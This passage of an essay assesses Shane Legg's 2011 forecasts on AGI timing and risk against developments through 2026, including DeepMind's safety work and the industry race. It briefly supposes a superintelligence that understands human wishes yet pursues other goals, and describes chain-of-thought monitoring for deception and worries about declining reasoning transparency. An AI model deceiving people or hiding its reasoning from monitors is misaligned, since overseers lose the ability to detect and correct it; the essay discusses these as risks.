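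Legg's main reason for optimism was that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values. He thought many pessimists had failed to update their views. This is a good answer to the old fear that a machine would take an instruction literally and miss its obvious meaning, because a language model trained on huge amounts of human writing rarely makes that mistake. It is a weaker answer to pessimists who never thought understanding was the hard part. A superintelligent machine could understand what people want, as a con man understands his victims, and still pursue something else.

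In April 2025 Legg and many colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on preventing harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. They treat the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of such a harm, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Because Legg had so many co-authors, the paper's wording is also a poor guide to his own views.

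The DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI and its effects on society, opened in September 2026 with Legg as managing editor. Its three directors are Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. In their essay introducing the institute, they name cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, and add "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg therefore still names both of the dangers he ranked highest in 2011, AI and engineered pathogens.

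The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view, according to its disclaimer. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) quotes the directors as expecting contributors to disagree and to "likely change their minds". None of the first essays was by Legg alone, though they would seem a natural place for a personal estimate of the risk.

That week Legg also told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety. A few days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models without pausing altogether. Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and thought people still had to discuss how to do it, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. This cautious endorsement went further than anything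 he told Kruel in 2011, when none of his eight answers suggested slowing down.

### Human-level AI by 2028

Legg's forecasts of when AI will reach human level are much easier to follow over time, because he has kept giving numbers.

| Date | What he was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Human-level AI, if no catastrophe comes first | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | "Human level AGI", on a similar condition | Mean 2028, mode 2025 |
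| 2023 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full AGI | Within a decade |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |

Only one of the three years he gave Kruel has passed. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2018 at 10%, and nobody had built it by then. An event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this is weak evidence about his judgement. The 2028 date predates the interview. Legg told TIME that he settled on it more than two decades ago, when he was a software engineer and had just read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power.

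In December 2011, Legg posted a forecast on his blog that looks like his June one but is considerably bolder. He said he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal curve is a bell curve stretched to the right, so the mode (the single most likely year) comes first, then the median (the year with even odds on either side), then the mean (the average). If μ and σ set the position and width of the curve, the mode is *e*^(μ−σ²) and the mean is *e*^(μ+σ²/2). Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16, which makes σ about 0.37 and puts the median at about 2027.

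The same curve gives human-level AI a 10% chance by about 2021 and a 90% chance by about 2036. (Starting the count in 2000 instead shifts each date by only about two years.) In June he had given Kruel 2050 as his 90% year. Perhaps he used "mean" loosely, or didn't intend anyone to calculate the tails. Taken literally, though, the blog post's forecast would look doubtful if human-level AI hadn't arrived by the late 2030s, more than a decade before the 90% year he gave Kruel.

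The later forecasts also have a different target, minimal AGI. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defined it as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. He thought existing systems fell short of even minimal AGI because they were so uneven, with superhuman knowledge of languages and facts but fragile reasoning, fragile visual understanding and trouble learning continually.

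It isn't obvious whether minimal AGI is easier to reach than the "human-level" machine of 2011. Minimal AGI could be no better than an ordinary person at designing AI, and many people who worried about human-level machines in 2011 meant something more capable. But Legg said in 2011 that a human-level machine would be worse than people at some things. A system that beat people at most tasks but could not learn on the job might have counted as human-level then, and would probably fail his test for minimal AGI now. The definition also matters for the 5–50% range, because it determines when the year it covers begins.

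Legg has repeated the same forecast for 15 years, but the passing of time should have lowered it unless he had other reasons to raise it. In June 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018 and a further 40% chance between then and 2028. Once 2018 had passed without it, 40 points remained out of 90, which is 44%. If those 40 points are spread evenly across the ten years, 32 of them had passed by 2026, leaving 8 out of 58, or about 14%. Someone who had learned nothing since 2011 except that human-level AI had not arrived would therefore have given 2028 a chance of about 14%, while Legg's forecast was still 50% in September 2026. The difference is probably due partly to recent progress having impressed him and partly to minimal AGI being an easier target than human-level AI.

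He had sounded at least as confident that July. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese profile of a DeepMind philosopher, reports Legg's view that the gaps in existing models would close within one to three years.

In an old interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the world was in the AGI era, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that AGI had arrived. By September 2026, Legg himself had told the Financial Times that this was premature. 凤凰网 reports that he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

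It is too early to judge the 2028 forecast, but it has held up well compared with other people's. By Legg's account, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio used to think his date was crazy. In 2023 both moved to a range of five to 20 years, which begins in 2028. In the same 2011 interview, Legg also expected a boom in AI around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so he was perhaps two years early.

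### Games and the "proto-AGI"

In his last question, Kruel asked Legg to name a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg said "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from a raw stream of perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another.

His own company, DeepMind, did much of the work on this. In 2015 it published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but the researchers trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in one carried over to another. In 2024 DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that uses the screen image to control the keyboard and mouse in nine video games. On average, versions trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the missing game as versions trained on that game alone.

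SIMA may not meet the milestone, because it learned from recordings of human players and carried out short instructions instead of playing whole games to win. If it does, Kruel's five years end in 2029, close to Legg's main forecast. But Legg only said "getting close", which is too vague to hold him to a particular year.

He was more specific in the December 2011 blog post, where he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, would learn nearly all of these abilities, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. When the eight years were up, a LessWrong member asked how close the field had come. Another member answered that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed separately, but as far as he knew nobody had tried to combine them.

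DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some LessWrong readers accepted it as the proto-AGI, but it was more than two years late and did not process sound. One reader guessed that a determined team could have built something suitable in 2019. That may be true, but Legg had predicted that he would see such a system, not just that one could be built, so this forecast was a near miss.

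### Safety before AGI

Legg had doubted that researchers could get far with provably friendly AI before they understood how AGI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until then.

Much of what has happened since supports him. For example, many current models work through a problem in ordinary written language before they answer, and researchers now check this "chain of thought" for signs of deception, either by reading it themselves or by having another program read it. Nobody could have planned this in 2011, because it depends on how the models happened to turn out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two of Legg's colleagues, argue in one of the first essays on the DeepMind Institute's site that developers must try to preserve this ability to read a model's reasoning.

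The same example shows the risk of waiting, since a safety method that depends on how today's models happen to work can stop working when the next ones are different. Shah and Dragan see a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. They think companies could keep building more capable models if they designed for transparency from the start, but this means making decisions about safety before the model exists, which is closer to the approach Legg doubted.

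By 2023 Legg thought that commonly used alignment methods were enough for the models of the day. He told TIME that Google was doing nothing special to align Gemini, which was still in preparation and would be its largest model yet. He expected that "more interesting alignment techniques" might become necessary one or two generations later. Google has since released those generations, so by his schedule such techniques may now be necessary. His forecast of a 70% chance of a solution by 2028 is still open, and it will be difficult to settle because people would have to agree on what counts as a solution.

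### Money, awareness and the arms race

Legg told Kruel that reducing the risk needed "much more" money, but that money alone would not help much and might make things worse. He thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, and expected serious study of the risk to "remain fringe" until people began to believe that human-level AGI might come within their lifetimes.

The subject certainly was fringe. Scott Alexander recalls on Slate Star Codex that around 2007 people usually responded that they would take it seriously when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Later they objected that real AI experts weren't worried. That became hard to sustain in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio said they expected AGI sooner than they had before, and then signed the statement on extinction. This is the order Legg predicted, in which people believe in AGI first and become concerned about its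 risks later.

But the prediction was not perfect. In the 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, researchers on average expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, within the lifetimes of most people working in the field, though people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply. The study of AI risk still stayed marginal for years afterward. Believing that AGI could arrive in 25 years was apparently not enough to change that, and it may have taken a machine that people could talk to.

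Legg also called awareness of the risk "too low", a claim that would need qualifying now. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, and Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind, publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). The debate soon spread to lawmakers, investors and the general public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

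In 2011, Legg feared that wider concern would coincide with a secret panic and an arms race. Companies did begin to race, at about the time mainstream researchers began to worry. After ChatGPT succeeded, Hassabis said that OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto the lawn and that it was now wartime. Google moved its language-model researchers into DeepMind, whose scientists lost much of their freedom to choose their own projects. According to 虎嗅网, four technology giants plan to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

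Legg was wrong about the secrecy, at least for companies, which have competed in full view of customers and shareholders. He also seems to have been wrong about the motive. Google was afraid of losing business to a rival's product, and there is little sign that fear of superintelligence set off the race. Governments are harder to judge, since a secret panic would leave little public evidence.

The effects are close to what Legg feared. Hassabis has admitted that such fierce commercial competition was not what he planned, and that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully. Shah and Dragan warn that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable, and they see a role for regulation. Google has agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind's founders made a ban on military use a condition of selling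 the company to Google in 2014.
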